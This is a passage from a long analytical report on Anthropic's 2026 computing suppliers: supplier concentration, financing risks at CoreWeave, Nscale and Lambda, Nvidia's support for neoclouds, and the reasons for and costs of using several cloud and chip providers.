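| Amazon | $110.0 billion (18%) | $110.0 billion (21%) | $110.0 billion (17%) |
| Total | $614.7 billion | $516.2 billion | $641.2 billion |

The table leaves out AMD, because the price of its chips is not public, and Volta, whose choice of chips is unclear. It also excludes Akamai's ordinary processors and leases that cover only buildings. It therefore omits hundreds of billions of dollars of Anthropic's commitments, and the shares could change considerably if Anthropic published a full breakdown.

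A standard way to measure concentration is to square each supplier's share, add up the squares and divide 1 by the result. This gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would be just as concentrated. For the first column of figures, the calculation by chip designer is:

1 ÷ (0.40² + 0.42² + 0.18²) ≈ 2.7

The same $614.7 billion is spread over eight contractors, counting Broadcom separately from Google, and the calculation for these contractors gives about 6.0. By this measure, Anthropic's supply is less than half as spread out as it appears from its list of contractors.

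Nvidia's share is smaller when measured by electrical power instead of money. GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, lists up to five gigawatts from Amazon and five gigawatts of TPUs from Google and Broadcom. AMD has agreed to provide two gigawatts. The known Nvidia contracts come to roughly 2.4 gigawatts, including up to one from Microsoft but not SpaceX's later additions. On these figures, Nvidia's share would be about a sixth. Part of the difference between the two measures is that the dollar figure for Amazon is a minimum, while its five gigawatts are a maximum.

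Both measures understate how much Anthropic depends on Google. Besides designing the TPUs and renting many of them out, Google guarantees the rent on the Kentucky and Louisiana sites and has promised Anthropic up to $20 billion more in financing.

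## Late 2026: can CoreWeave and the other smaller suppliers deliver?

CoreWeave and Nscale both lose money, so they need lenders, investors or customers' advance payments to provide the capacity they have promised. In autumn 2026 that money became much more expensive. On 2 November Anthropic added a warning to its prospectus that if its suppliers' financing failed or cost more, their capacity "may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered" (quoted by Cape Fear Advisors).

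In the same amendment, Anthropic counted about $213.8 billion of its $895.4 billion of commitments as conditional or open to termination, for example because a supplier still needed financing, a site or regulatory approval. Only $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion falls due by the end of September 2027. The SpaceX agreements must be mostly outside this category, because two months of payments at their full rate would exceed $4.3 billion. The contracts at risk are therefore mainly for capacity Anthropic wants from late 2027 on.

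### How a neocloud pays for a site

A neocloud usually starts with a customer's signed contract. A subsidiary of the neocloud borrows against that contract, buys the chips and installs them in a rented building. Once the machines are running, the customer's fees repay the loan, and the parent company gets what is left.

CoreWeave agreed a loan of this kind in December 2026. The six-year, $4.3 billion loan is for Nvidia equipment for its contract with Meta, and lenders offered more than $8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Sets Terms on $4.3 Billion GPU-Backed Loan as Stock Slips* (2026). That demand probably helped CoreWeave get a better rate. Voltgrid News' *CoreWeave Reportedly Markets $4.3B GPU Loan Tied to Meta Contract* (2026) reported an initial offer of 3.25 percentage points above a benchmark, and 钛媒体's *CoreWeave称已落实2027年底前积压订单所需融资* (2026) reported a final rate of 3 points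 above SOFR, a benchmark for overnight dollar loans. CoreWeave can draw the money in stages, so it doesn't have to borrow the full amount before it needs the chips.

In the example below, a neocloud borrows $2 billion for six years to buy chips for a six-year contract. The customer pays $600 million a year, and electricity, rent and staff cost $150 million, which leaves $450 million a year for the loan.

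| | Yearly loan payment | Left over each year |
|---|---|---|
| Building opens on time, 7% interest | $420 million | $30 million |
| Building opens on time, 10% interest | $459 million | –$9 million |
| One year late, 7% interest, loan still ends after six years | $522 million | –$72 million |
| One year late, 7% interest, contract and loan both end a year later | $449 million | $1 million |

A rise of three percentage points turns a small surplus into a loss. A late building does more damage if the lenders insist on the original end date, because a year's interest is added to the debt and the company has only five years of fees to repay it. If the customer and the lenders both agree to wait, the company roughly breaks even. The example leaves out rent on the empty building, which would make the delay more expensive in either case.

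When an outside developer working for CoreWeave fell behind schedule in 2025, the affected customer accepted later delivery and extended the contract's end date, so CoreWeave kept the full value of the contract, according to Fortune (2025). A customer is more likely to accept a delay when it can't easily find the same chips elsewhere.

### CoreWeave's third quarter

CoreWeave's results of 10 November showed fast growth, with interest payments growing equally fast. The table combines figures from *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026) and *CoreWeave’s Backlog Reaches About $104 Billion as Interest Expense Hits $640 Million* (EconoTimes, 2026). The fourth-quarter revenue is CoreWeave's forecast for the year minus its revenue for the first three quarters.

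| | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 | Fourth quarter 2026, forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $2.58 billion | $3.66 billion | $4.7–5.0 billion |
| Net interest expense | $640 million | $846 million | $1.05–1.15 billion |
| Interest as a share of revenue | 25% | 23% | About 23% |
| Net loss | $626 million | $709 million | Not given |
| Backlog at the end of the quarter | About $104 billion | About $132.5 billion | Not given |

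CoreWeave owed about $46.9 billion at the end of September. Its operating income for the quarter, $207 million, covered only about a fourth of the interest. Operating income understates the cash available to pay interest because it subtracts depreciation, the yearly loss in value of equipment the company has already bought. But CoreWeave will eventually have to replace its chips, and it has to repay the loans as well as pay the interest.

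Investors were already worried. CoreWeave's shares fell more than 40% in about a month during October and early November, and the yields on some of its bonds rose above 16%, according to Wheatley (2026), in *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat*. On 19 November Patience put the yield on CoreWeave's unsecured bonds at around 15%. A bond's yield is the return a buyer gets at the current price, so these figures show roughly what CoreWeave would have to offer on new bonds. They don't change what it pays on bonds it has already sold.

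Unsecured bonds yield so much more than the chip-backed loans because fees from a contract go to the subsidiary's lenders before anything reaches the parent company, whose unsecured bondholders have no claim on particular chips. In November, early talks about a loan backed by customer contracts, probably the one for Meta, pointed to a yield of 7% to 7.5%. At that rate, interest on $4.3 billion would be about $310 million a year, compared with $645 million at 15%.

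CoreWeave's chief financial officer, Nitin Agrawal, told analysts that the company did not intend to issue more unsecured debt at the parent-company level through 2027 "at current yields". Chief executive Michael Intrator said most of the capital CoreWeave needed for 2027 would come from customers' advance payments and from hardware partners such as Nvidia. CoreWeave expected about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits within three months.

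Intrator called the results a "breakout quarter", while one analyst whom Dina quoted called CoreWeave "a structurally challenged business". Intrator argues that CoreWeave has to pay for new sites before they earn anything, so rapid growth temporarily lowers its profits. If he is right, interest should fall as a share of revenue as more sites open. That share fell only slightly between the second and third quarters, and CoreWeave's forecast implies little change in the fourth.

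Elon Musk went further on 25 October, when he wrote on X that debt markets had almost entirely closed to companies that depend on AI data centres. He predicted that many neoclouds would fail or merge. His company SpaceX competes with them by renting out computing capacity. Six weeks after his post, lenders offered nearly double what CoreWeave wanted for the Meta loan. Lenders had become selective, but they were still willing to finance a contract with a rich customer.

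### The $9.5 billion that CoreWeave raised in December

On 7 December CoreWeave announced that it had lined up more than $9.5 billion and that this completed the funding for its existing backlog through 2027. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *CoreWeave, Who Borrowed, and Who Pays*, divided the total into four parts:

- the $4.3 billion loan for the Meta contract
- $3 billion from the trading firm Jane Street for shares and warrants
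- about $650 million from selling shares on the stock market
- more than $1.5 billion that a new, unnamed customer will pay in advance

Jane Street, which is also a CoreWeave customer, paid $3 billion for 50 million shares. That is $60 a share, 25% more than the latest closing price of about $48 (Stanciuc, 2026, *CoreWeave says it has funded its AI cloud contracts through 2027*). In April it had paid $109 a share. Jane Street also received the right to buy another 50 million shares at $95 each, which Cape Fear Advisors valued at $0.9 billion to $1.6 billion. If the $3 billion paid for both the shares and this right, the shares themselves cost $28 to $42 each, less than the market price.

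CoreWeave owes the customer computing in return for the advance payment, and may have to refund the money if the contract becomes cancellable.

CoreWeave says it is funded through 2027, but according to 钛媒体, that covers only the money needed by the parent company. Subsidiaries may still have to borrow for chips, and new contracts will need more funding. Still, CoreWeave had found a way to keep building without selling unsecured bonds at 15%. Its existing shareholders bore much of the cost, because it sold Jane Street new shares for little more than half the April price.

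### Whether Anthropic has received anything from CoreWeave

By 7 December neither company had announced that any of Anthropic's capacity at CoreWeave was running. CoreWeave had promised the first capacity for "later this year", so it could still deliver on time, and it may already have delivered some without announcing it.

The indirect evidence is encouraging. CoreWeave had more than 1.7 gigawatts of active power at the end of September, which in May had been its target for the end of the year. EconoTimes reported that it now expects more than 1.85 gigawatts by year-end. The increase since June would be about 350 megawatts, roughly three to four times what the whole Anthropic contract would provide at the unconfirmed price of $6.8 billion. CoreWeave doesn't say which customers are using the new sites.

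CoreWeave has probably also raised money for Anthropic's chips. In the third quarter it closed a $2.6 billion loan, the same size as the Anthropic-linked loan for which lenders had wanted a higher return in July. Anthropic still lacks an investment-grade credit rating, which may explain why lenders were more demanding then than when they competed for the Meta loan.

Neither company has announced a larger contract. CoreWeave's backlog grew by about $28.5 billion in the third quarter, even after $3.66 billion in revenue, so customers must have added around $32 billion. Some of that could be Anthropic's, but CoreWeave published no breakdown. The new customer behind the December prepayment can't be Anthropic, because CoreWeave already counted Anthropic as a customer in the spring.

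### Lambda's missed deadline

Lambda's difficulty arose well before construction. On 10 November, about ten weeks after news of the contract, Anthropic disclosed that it had the right to cancel $34.9 billion of computing from Lambda. It said it had no current intention of doing so.

Accounts differ on what Lambda failed to do. 金融界's *Anthropic新增约100亿美元算力采购承诺 Lambda协议存取消风险* (2026) reported that Lambda hadn't built the data centre in time, while Patience wrote that it had missed a lease deadline. The missed deadline is the better explanation, because nobody could have expected Lambda to build a data centre in ten weeks, and Cape Fear Advisors had reported a week earlier that the $34.9 billion depended on Lambda securing a lease for the building.

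Anthropic has good reasons to wait. Cancelling would not produce chips, and another supplier would probably take as long to find a site. Its right to cancel also strengthens its position if it wants to renegotiate the price or the delivery dates. Neither a cancellation nor a completed lease had become public by 7 December.

### The money Nscale still has to find

Under its contract with Anthropic, worth up to $44.6 billion, Nscale must make its "best efforts" to obtain financing. This means it must make a serious attempt, but lenders may still refuse.

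Dina (2026), in *Nscale’s IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt*, reported that Nscale needs at least another $30 billion for the Anthropic campus. Nscale's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was only $307.5 million, and its net loss was $1.69 billion. Lenders were willing to back it on a large scale, and its debt rose from $137 million at the end of June to $5.5 billion three months later, but it still needs more than five times that amount.

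Nscale also has little experience of delivering on this scale. In November, about $6.4 billion, or 6%, of its $105.8 billion in active and signed contracts was active. CoreWeave was further along, with 37% of its contracted power running at the end of September.

Even so, Anthropic and Nscale were negotiating a second contract in October. It would cover another 460 megawatts and also be worth about $45 billion, according to Radar Digital's *Nscale and Anthropic negotiate new US$ 45 billion deal* (2026). A second contract might help Nscale borrow by giving lenders more future revenue to rely on. But it would double what Nscale had to build, and make Anthropic more dependent on a supplier whose first site for Anthropic doesn't open until late 2027.

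### Nvidia becomes more selective

Nvidia has an obvious reason to help the neoclouds, which spend most of their borrowed money on its chips. It has invested in several of them, guaranteed some of their obligations and agreed to rent capacity they can't sell. In September it committed $2 billion of the more than $3 billion Nscale raised in convertible financing, which investors can exchange for shares.

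Investors began to doubt this support after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November. Five days later his interim successor, Colette Kress, said Nvidia would be "disciplined and selective" in supporting neoclouds and would look closely at which companies it helped with financing. Many investors had feared worse, and CoreWeave's shares rose 9% in late trading, according to MarketWatch's *CoreWeave's stock pops* (2026).

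Nvidia's commitments to neoclouds fell from $36 billion to $32 billion in a quarter, but its maximum exposure under financial guarantees rose from $108.5 billion to $118 billion, according to inews24's *엔비디아, AI 투자 '옥석 가리기'* (2026). So Nvidia had not withdrawn, despite Kress's change of tone.

The conditions on Nvidia's neocloud commitments matter more to Anthropic than the totals. The commitments take effect only when a company has financed its equipment and its data centre is running, and Nvidia can reduce or cancel some of them. They can reassure a lender about what happens after a site opens, but they don't protect the lender if the site never opens, which is the main danger for Nscale and Lambda.

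Nvidia has a commercial reason to keep supporting neoclouds such as CoreWeave. Tunguz (2026), *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals*, notes that hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data-centre products in the quarter while designing chips to replace them. Neoclouds and AI developers bought $47.5 billion. Tunguz, a venture capitalist, thinks tighter financing would make Nvidia more dependent on the hyperscalers. The neoclouds' and developers' share of sales did fall, but only from 45.3% to 44.1%, which could be ordinary variation.

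### What Anthropic would lose

Anthropic generally doesn't pay for capacity that a supplier fails to deliver, so it would mainly lose time, which can be expensive. Parekh, drawing on an analysis by The Information, put the benefit of opening data centres early at $1.3 billion for each month gained, and said Anthropic was pressing its partners to work faster.

If Nscale delivered its 460 megawatts six months late, Anthropic would save about $3.7 billion in fees. But renting the same amount of power at SpaceX's June rate would cost $6.7 billion to $7.8 billion, so Anthropic would spend an extra $3 billion to $4 billion.

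Anthropic might not find a replacement for Nscale's delayed capacity. 22V Research's estimates imply that each megawatt serving customers brings in about $45 million a year. If half of Nscale's capacity would have served customers, Anthropic would lose about $5.2 billion in sales over the six months, about $1.5 billion more than it saved in fees. It would also lose the research it had planned for the other half. But if the price of Claude's output fell to the level in 22V's pessimistic case, the lost sales would be only about $3 billion, and the delay would save Anthropic money.

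If one neocloud failed to deliver, Anthropic would still have most of its planned capacity. Parekh put that capacity at 5 gigawatts in 2026, 9.5 in 2027 and more than 15 in 2028. If Lambda charges about $16 million a year per megawatt, its contract and Nscale's would together provide around 820 megawatts, or a little over 5% of the 2028 total.

If Nscale or Lambda is late, Anthropic would most likely fill the gap with capacity it already rents. Cape Fear Advisors expected Anthropic to drop SpaceX first when cheaper long-term capacity arrived, so a delay would probably make Anthropic keep SpaceX for longer, though SpaceX can also end the agreements. Anthropic can also buy more from the hyperscalers. Its November filing showed about $10 billion of new commitments to Microsoft and Google through 2033, according to 金融界. But Patience noted that relying on the hyperscalers gives them more influence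 over Anthropic's costs.

If neither option provided enough, Anthropic would have to limit customers' usage or do less research. It had little spare capacity by November. In a Futurum survey that Patience cited, 62% of companies using Claude said that usage limits or capacity caps had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days, compared with 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Gemini. Some of those companies may have been on plans too small for their needs, but customers would probably notice a long delay.

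Anthropic could also help a struggling supplier by paying in advance, as other customers have done for CoreWeave. It can afford to, since it raised about $81.3 billion when it went public in November. But if the supplier then failed, Anthropic would lose money as well as time, and might have to compete with the supplier's lenders to get any of the money back.

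## Why Anthropic uses several suppliers: the reasons tested

Anthropic has given several reasons for renting from so many companies, including growing demand, lower costs and less dependence on any one supplier. Analysts have added others, such as bargaining power. One contract can serve several purposes, so these statements don't show which reasons mattered most. But each reason predicts something different about which suppliers Anthropic would choose and how much it would pay them.

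### No supplier had enough capacity soon enough

In its prospectus, Anthropic says its models depend on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute" and calls the market for it "intensely competitive", Forlini reported. In April 2026, Amazon and Google could each promise about five gigawatts of capacity, but most of it would arrive in 2027 or later, and Anthropic was already limiting its subscribers' usage.

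Anthropic was willing to pay extra for chips that were already running, as we would expect if timing was the problem. It paid SpaceX more per GPU than a Blackwell chip cost on the spot market, and it raised its usage limits on the day it announced the agreement. It also treats such chips as a stopgap. The prospectus, as quoted by Cape Fear Advisors, describes plans to "backfill the short-term compute we procure during periods of high demand" with cheaper long-term capacity.

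Anthropic also tried to reduce demand. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) reported that the company had changed its business pricing so that the heaviest users paid more.

Larger companies were looking for capacity too. Google agreed to rent GPUs from SpaceX even though it has its own chips. According to Vested Finance's *Anthropic is spending billions to make sure AI demand never runs out*, a post for investors, Google and Microsoft both held talks with Nscale before Anthropic took the capacity. The post presents this as a sign of scarcity, but both companies dropped out after reviewing their needs, which suggests they were not desperate for chips.

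Customers were still running into limits in the autumn. In the Futurum survey of November 2026, 62% of companies using Claude reported slowed or blocked work, against 37% for ChatGPT. Patience doesn't give the number of companies, but the 25-point gap is too large to be a fluke of a small sample. With only 100 randomly chosen users of each product, chance would typically move the difference by about seven percentage points.

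The survey is weaker evidence about the cause. The question covered rate limits, capacity caps and plan allowances together, so a company on too small a plan would count as "blocked" even if Anthropic had idle chips. Claude's customers may also do more programming with agents, which uses up an allowance faster than chat does. A single survey can't show whether the new suppliers helped, because the figure might have been higher without them.

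A shortage of computing explains the contracts of 2026 better than it explains why Anthropic uses three families of chips, a choice it made years earlier. But while Amazon was still developing Trainium2, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis was already writing that Anthropic's biggest difficulty would be getting enough computing to keep up with OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

### Sending each job to the chip that does it most cheaply

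In its prospectus, Anthropic also credits its mix of chips with keeping costs down. In a May 2026 interview on the podcast Invest Like the Best (*Krishna Rao*, 2026), Anthropic's chief financial officer described using the three chip families interchangeably.

Anthropic does much of its computing on alternatives to Nvidia chips. *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025) reported that Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips made up most of the infrastructure for training and running Claude Opus 4.5, one of the best models of its time. Anthropic's choice of these chips suggests that they were not poor value. But Google and Amazon were offering the most capacity and had both invested in Anthropic, so price may not have been the deciding factor.

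The cost figures don't isolate the saving either. The November amendment refers to "underlying compute efficiency improvements" in the third quarter, partly offset by expensive short-term capacity. Some of those improvements could have come from moving work between chips, and some from models or software that need less computing for the same answer.

IDC (2026), a market research firm, argued that Anthropic's largest new capacity agreement, with SpaceX, still relied on Nvidia, and that this weakened the case that Amazon's and Google's chips could replace Nvidia's for the biggest expansions. But SpaceX first offered a little over 300 megawatts, while Amazon had just promised up to five gigawatts of mostly Trainium capacity. The SpaceX agreement is better evidence that Nvidia's chips were the ones available that month.

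Cost is therefore a believable reason for the long contracts with Amazon and Google, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic bought Nvidia capacity at a premium.

### Which suppliers train Claude and which run it

Choosing a chip for each job also means deciding where to train models and where to serve customers. Anthropic has published only scattered remarks about this, so the last column of the table is partly guesswork.

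| Supplier | What the companies have said | Most likely use |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Anthropic's "primary" training partner; Trainium2 chips both train and serve Claude | Both |
| Google | Anthropic has trained models on Google's machines, and TPUs served some of the Claude API in August 2025 | Both |
| Microsoft | Azure customers can buy Claude through Microsoft Foundry | Mainly inference |
| SpaceX | The capacity would directly help Pro and Max subscribers | Mainly inference |
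| CoreWeave | "Development and deployment" of Claude | Mainly inference, perhaps some research |
| Nscale and Lambda | Use not announced | Either; large blocks of new, similar chips would suit training |
| Akamai | Growing demand for CPUs | Running the code that agents write, for customers or during training |

Anthropic must do a lot of its research on Amazon's and Google's capacity. "Research" here includes small experiments and reinforcement learning as well as large training runs. According to Downing, less than a third of Anthropic's computing costs in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers. SpaceX's chips began to arrive only in May, and most of the other large contracts had not started, so Amazon and Google probably supplied much of the remaining computing.

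TensorFeed divides the work more neatly, in a table that assigns "primary training" to Trainium and both training and inference to TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs. It also proposes inference for Microsoft's Maia 200 chip, which it says Anthropic was discussing but had not agreed to use. The Trainium label fits Amazon's title as primary training partner but omits the chips' use in serving Claude.

Anthropic may not divide its computing among different uses in fixed shares. It holds daily meetings to allocate computing among model development, its own staff's use and customers, according to the podcast Invest Like the Best. A block of chips could therefore serve customers during a busy week and run experiments the next.

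### Bargaining power over price

This argument comes mainly from analysts. Patel and colleagues joke in their article's subtitle that the more TPUs AI companies buy, the more they save on GPUs. A company whose software runs on both can threaten to give its next large order to Google unless a seller of Nvidia capacity lowers its price. The threat wouldn't be convincing from a company that depends on Nvidia's software.

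Anthropic probably had more influence over Amazon than over its other suppliers. SemiAnalysis argued that Amazon's chip business needed "anchor customers", large early buyers whose orders give a new product a market. Anthropic became one, and its engineers had input into the design of later Trainium chips. It is not publicly known whether Anthropic also got a lower price.

The public prices don't show much bargaining power. Nscale and Lambda both charge about $16 million a year per megawatt. Competition may have pushed them to the same price, or both may have charged the market rate. When Anthropic and Nscale negotiated a second contract in October, the reported terms were again 460 megawatts for about $45 billion, so doubling the order apparently brought no discount.

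Minimum commitments also weaken Anthropic's threat to leave. Suppose Anthropic must spend $11 billion a year with a supplier, plans to spend $15 billion, and demands a 10% discount on the full $15 billion. The supplier earns a 25% margin.

| | Cost of giving the discount | Profit lost if Anthropic takes its business elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum commitment | $1.5 billion | $3.75 billion |
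| Minimum of $11 billion | $1.5 billion | $1.0 billion |

The supplier should concede if there is no minimum, but the minimum leaves only $4 billion of sales at risk, which makes refusing cheaper than conceding. The threat would be even weaker in 2026 because the supplier could easily find another customer for the chips, a possibility the example leaves out.

Anthropic's best chance to bargain comes before it signs a contract. Patience points out that the hyperscalers own most of the capacity Anthropic uses, which gives them "considerable say" over Anthropic's costs and, in turn, over what Claude's customers pay.

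### Keeping Claude running when a supplier fails

Spreading capacity across cloud companies should protect Anthropic if one has an outage. Anthropic's router could send requests to machines elsewhere, as long as those machines already hold the right model and have room for the extra work.

The main expense in protecting against a supplier's failure is spare capacity. Suppose four equal suppliers are each 90% busy and one fails. The other three can handle only five-sixths of the requests. To serve everybody, all four would have to leave a quarter of their capacity idle in normal times. With ten equal suppliers, a tenth would be enough, so the protection gets cheaper as suppliers are added. Anthropic could also pause some research and use those chips for customers, though engineers would need to prepare the machines in advance.

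An outage in Amazon's cloud provided a real test on 20 October 2025. It began in the company's North Virginia data centres shortly after midnight Pacific time. Riddle and O'Brien's *‘The reality is it’s all very concentrated’* (2025) described this single cluster as a chokepoint for the world's internet. SiliconANGLE's *Hours-long AWS outage takes numerous services offline* (2025) reported that Amazon had fixed the problem by the afternoon. Users lost access to services including ChatGPT and the AI search service Perplexity.

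SiliconANGLE named those two as examples from "a long list", so its report doesn't show whether Claude stayed up. That is the most useful question about the outage, because Amazon was Anthropic's primary cloud provider.

ChatGPT's failure is a useful warning because OpenAI relied mainly on Microsoft's cloud at the time. A service with plenty of working accelerators can still fail if its login system or a database depends on the site with the fault. Claude had a similar problem on 2 March 2026, when most users who reported trouble couldn't log in, which more GPUs would not have fixed.

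Claude already ran on three kinds of chip in early 2026, but its users still had frequent trouble, which also gives little support to the idea that more suppliers mean fewer interruptions. Ookla counted 39 days with unusually many problem reports for Claude in the first quarter, compared with 7 for Gemini, 3 for Microsoft's Copilot and 2 for ChatGPT, according to Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026). Claude's rapid growth inflates its count, and ChatGPT had four of the five largest disruptions in the whole study, which began in January 2025.

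Anthropic dealt with a network fault in late March by shifting requests to healthy machines, which is some evidence that moving work helps. But having several suppliers can't provide much protection while they are all full.

### Depending less on rivals and shareholders

Anthropic itself warns in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could put their own needs first, and it presents Anthropic Direct, its leasing of chips in dedicated buildings, as a way to rely on them less. Converge Digest, a trade publication, considers the strategy a success and argues that Anthropic's model development no longer depends on any single supplier.

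It is reasonable to worry that the hyperscalers will put their own AI models ahead of Anthropic's. Axios noted that Amazon "has its own AI race to win". Google rented GPUs from SpaceX because it needed more capacity, so it may one day have to choose between Gemini and Claude when it assigns its own chips. The hyperscalers' shares in Anthropic give them a reason to treat it well but don't remove the conflict of interest.

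Anthropic's alternatives, however, still depend on the companies it wants to rely on less. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, examined the borrowing behind Anthropic's leased TPUs and Fluidstack's data centres:

- About $35 billion of debt pays for more than a gigawatt of TPU systems. Broadcom has agreed to support much of it, under certain conditions, if Anthropic stops paying.
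- Another $15.2 billion in loans pays for five data centres with 1.43 gigawatts for computers. Google provides conditional support if Fluidstack stops paying rent.

A guarantee of this kind doesn't necessarily let Google take back the chips in a Fluidstack building when Google runs short of capacity, so these sites may still protect Anthropic from a supplier that favours its own models. But if Google declined to guarantee the next building, lenders might charge more or refuse to lend.

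SpaceX is an even clearer exception, since it develops Grok and can end its agreements on 90 days' notice. PitchBook nevertheless raised its score for Anthropic's "compute independence" from 5.0 to 8.0 out of 10 after SpaceX disclosed the contract, reasoning that a fixed monthly price is easier to analyse than changing spot prices. A fixed price does make Anthropic's costs more predictable, but it doesn't show that the company is more independent.

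Anthropic has mostly divided its dependence among several rivals. This is still safer than depending on one, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft are unlikely to cut it off at the same time.

### Selling Claude through the cloud that customers already use

The main reason Microsoft and Anthropic gave for their November 2025 agreement was to let companies buy Claude through a cloud provider they already use. A company that keeps its data with Amazon, Google or Microsoft has already checked that provider's security and has a way to pay it, so it can buy Claude there without approving a new provider.

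The best evidence concerns Amazon, which sells Claude through Bedrock, its service for building software on AI models. SemiAnalysis estimated that the operating margin of Amazon's cloud business rose by 2.13 percentage points in one quarter of 2026, mainly because customers spent more on Claude through Bedrock. Other cloud companies' margins had been flat or falling. In June, PitchBook estimated that Amazon and Google might account for 15% to 30% of Anthropic's revenue. The range was wide because little information was public at the time.

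Anthropic keeps less from these sales than its revenue suggests, because it counts the customer's full payment as revenue and then pays the cloud company a share. This reason for using several suppliers also applies only to the three hyperscalers. SpaceX, Nscale and Lambda add computing capacity, but public accounts of their contracts don't mention selling Claude to their customers.

### What it costs to use so many suppliers

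#### Engineering

*Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, Podcast Digest's summary of the podcast, quotes Rao as recalling that "people said we were crazy" when the company started with the third generation of TPUs. Anthropic's engineers then spent years writing compilers and the software that assigns work to chips. Rao spends 30% to 40% of his time on computing, according to the same summary.

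Most of the cost of supporting another chip family doesn't grow with the number of chips. If it took 300 engineers at $1 million a year each, it would cost $300 million a year. That is under 1% of Anthropic's annual computing spending at its third-quarter rate, but it would be 30% for a company that spends $1 billion. Mistakes like the faults of August 2025 add to the cost, but they are harder to put a price on.

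#### Capacity that Anthropic can't replace quickly

In June, PitchBook estimated that an emergency move away from SpaceX would cost $3 billion to $5 billion. The figure covers duplicate capacity, changes to Anthropic's systems and the cost of slower service. It comes from one analyst, whose note doesn't show how he reached it.

The amount is plausible. If Anthropic paid SpaceX and a replacement supplier at the same time for three months, at $1.25 billion a month, the duplicate payments would come to $3.75 billion. But Anthropic has since agreed to rent much more, and at the later rate of $3.1 billion a month, the same overlap would cost $9.3 billion. The calculation assumes that another supplier has hundreds of thousands of GPUs available, which was doubtful in 2026.

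#### Fixed payments that overlap

Anthropic's contracts with different suppliers don't shrink when its sales fall. Kahn warned that these contracts could put heavy pressure on Anthropic's margins if demand slowed. A new supplier's capacity may also arrive while Anthropic is still paying for the capacity it was meant to replace.

How dangerous this is depends on revenue growth. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose by $6.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and by $5.4 billion in the third. Cape Fear Advisors calculated revenue for the following 12 months on two assumptions. The table compares the results with the $69.8 billion of commitments that Anthropic, in its 2 November amendment, expected to pay in the same period.

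| | Revenue, October 2026 to September 2027 | Commitments as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Growth keeps slowing as sharply as it did in the third quarter | $81.7 billion | 85% |
| Growth stays at the third-quarter rate of 47% a quarter | $193.6 billion | 36% |

In the first case, Anthropic would have only about $12 billion left for staff and everything else. It could cover a bad year from its cash, but it couldn't reduce the bill by dropping Google or Amazon. Their contracts allow that only after a serious breach. The SpaceX agreements are easier to leave, but even if Anthropic gave notice as early as possible, they would run until about April and May 2027.

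#### More places to protect the model

To run Claude at a new site, Anthropic has to put a copy of the model's weights there. These are the billions of numbers that training produces, and anyone who steals them can run the model without Anthropic's permission or safeguards. Encryption protects the weights in storage, but the chips have to decrypt them to run the model. Each new supplier therefore adds buildings, technicians and equipment that Anthropic must trust or guard against, and the buildings at Colossus belong to a competitor.

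One defence is to limit how fast data can leave the machines. A thief could copy an 800-gigabyte model in about 11 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, but would need more than a week at 10 megabits per second, which gives security staff time to notice. Anthropic said in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, that it had introduced such limits. The limits have to work at every site, because a thief needs only one copy.

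### How OpenAI and Google get their computing

OpenAI started with one main supplier, Microsoft, which was its exclusive cloud provider until January 2025. OpenAI signed its first contract with CoreWeave two months later and had raised its commitments to $22.4 billion by September. In December 2025 it agreed to spend more than $20 billion with Cerebras, which makes unusually large chips for inference, according to StationLM's podcast summary *Why Cerebras CEO Andrew Feldman Built The World's Largest Computer Chip*. The newsletter Roko's Basilisk reported that OpenAI then announced its own chip, Jalapeño, and expected the first units by the end of 2026.

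Anthropic and OpenAI began differently but ended up with similar lists of suppliers. This makes it less likely that Anthropic's list results mainly from its early experience with several kinds of chip. Both companies needed more computing than their first suppliers were providing.

Google had an advantage that neither of them could buy. It is on its seventh generation of TPUs and trains Gemini in its own data centres. In its early article on Anthropic, SemiAnalysis called Google the only company with both full control of its AI research and great chips of its own, and expected it to have by far the lowest cost of inference. Google also does not pay another cloud company's profit margin, and no rival cloud provider can take its chips away.

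But owning its chips hasn't given Google unlimited capacity, as its contract with SpaceX shows. In the Futurum survey, 32% of Gemini users reported limits, only slightly below the 37% of ChatGPT users who did. OpenAI rents from many companies and Google relies largely on itself, so the number of suppliers doesn't seem to explain why Claude's figure was so much higher. Anthropic's faster growth and cautious forecasts are better explanations.

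### Why Anthropic signed with CoreWeave

CoreWeave offered Anthropic no new type of chip, no investment and no service for selling Claude. This rules out sales as a reason for the agreement, and most of the argument about matching each job to the best chip. Anthropic might still use the "various" generations of Nvidia GPU to run simpler work on cheaper, older chips, but it could have done that with another Nvidia supplier.

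Bargaining power is also an unlikely reason. CoreWeave had sold most of its 2026 capacity, its prices were rising, and it could choose among customers. The contract might help Anthropic compare prices in later talks with other Nvidia suppliers, but that would be a small benefit for a multibillion-dollar commitment.

The agreement makes Anthropic slightly more independent because CoreWeave, unlike SpaceX and the hyperscalers, doesn't develop a rival to Claude. The agreement also gives Anthropic another place to run the version of Claude that uses Nvidia chips if Azure or SpaceX fails. Based on the unconfirmed $6.8 billion price, CoreWeave's estimated capacity under the agreement is roughly 83 to 125 megawatts, which could replace only part of what either Azure or SpaceX provides.

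The need for capacity explains the agreement best. Anthropic signed it during the worst of the spring shortage, and its software for Nvidia chips was ready. CoreWeave may also have been able to install Nvidia systems sooner than Amazon, which has to adapt them to its own network. SemiAnalysis says this work delays the systems' launch.

The timing of the agreement is consistent with Anthropic expecting a long shortage, since most of the chips would probably arrive in 2027. In May, CoreWeave told investors that it had already begun allocating capacity for 2027. If Anthropic had waited until summer to sign, other customers might have taken the chips.
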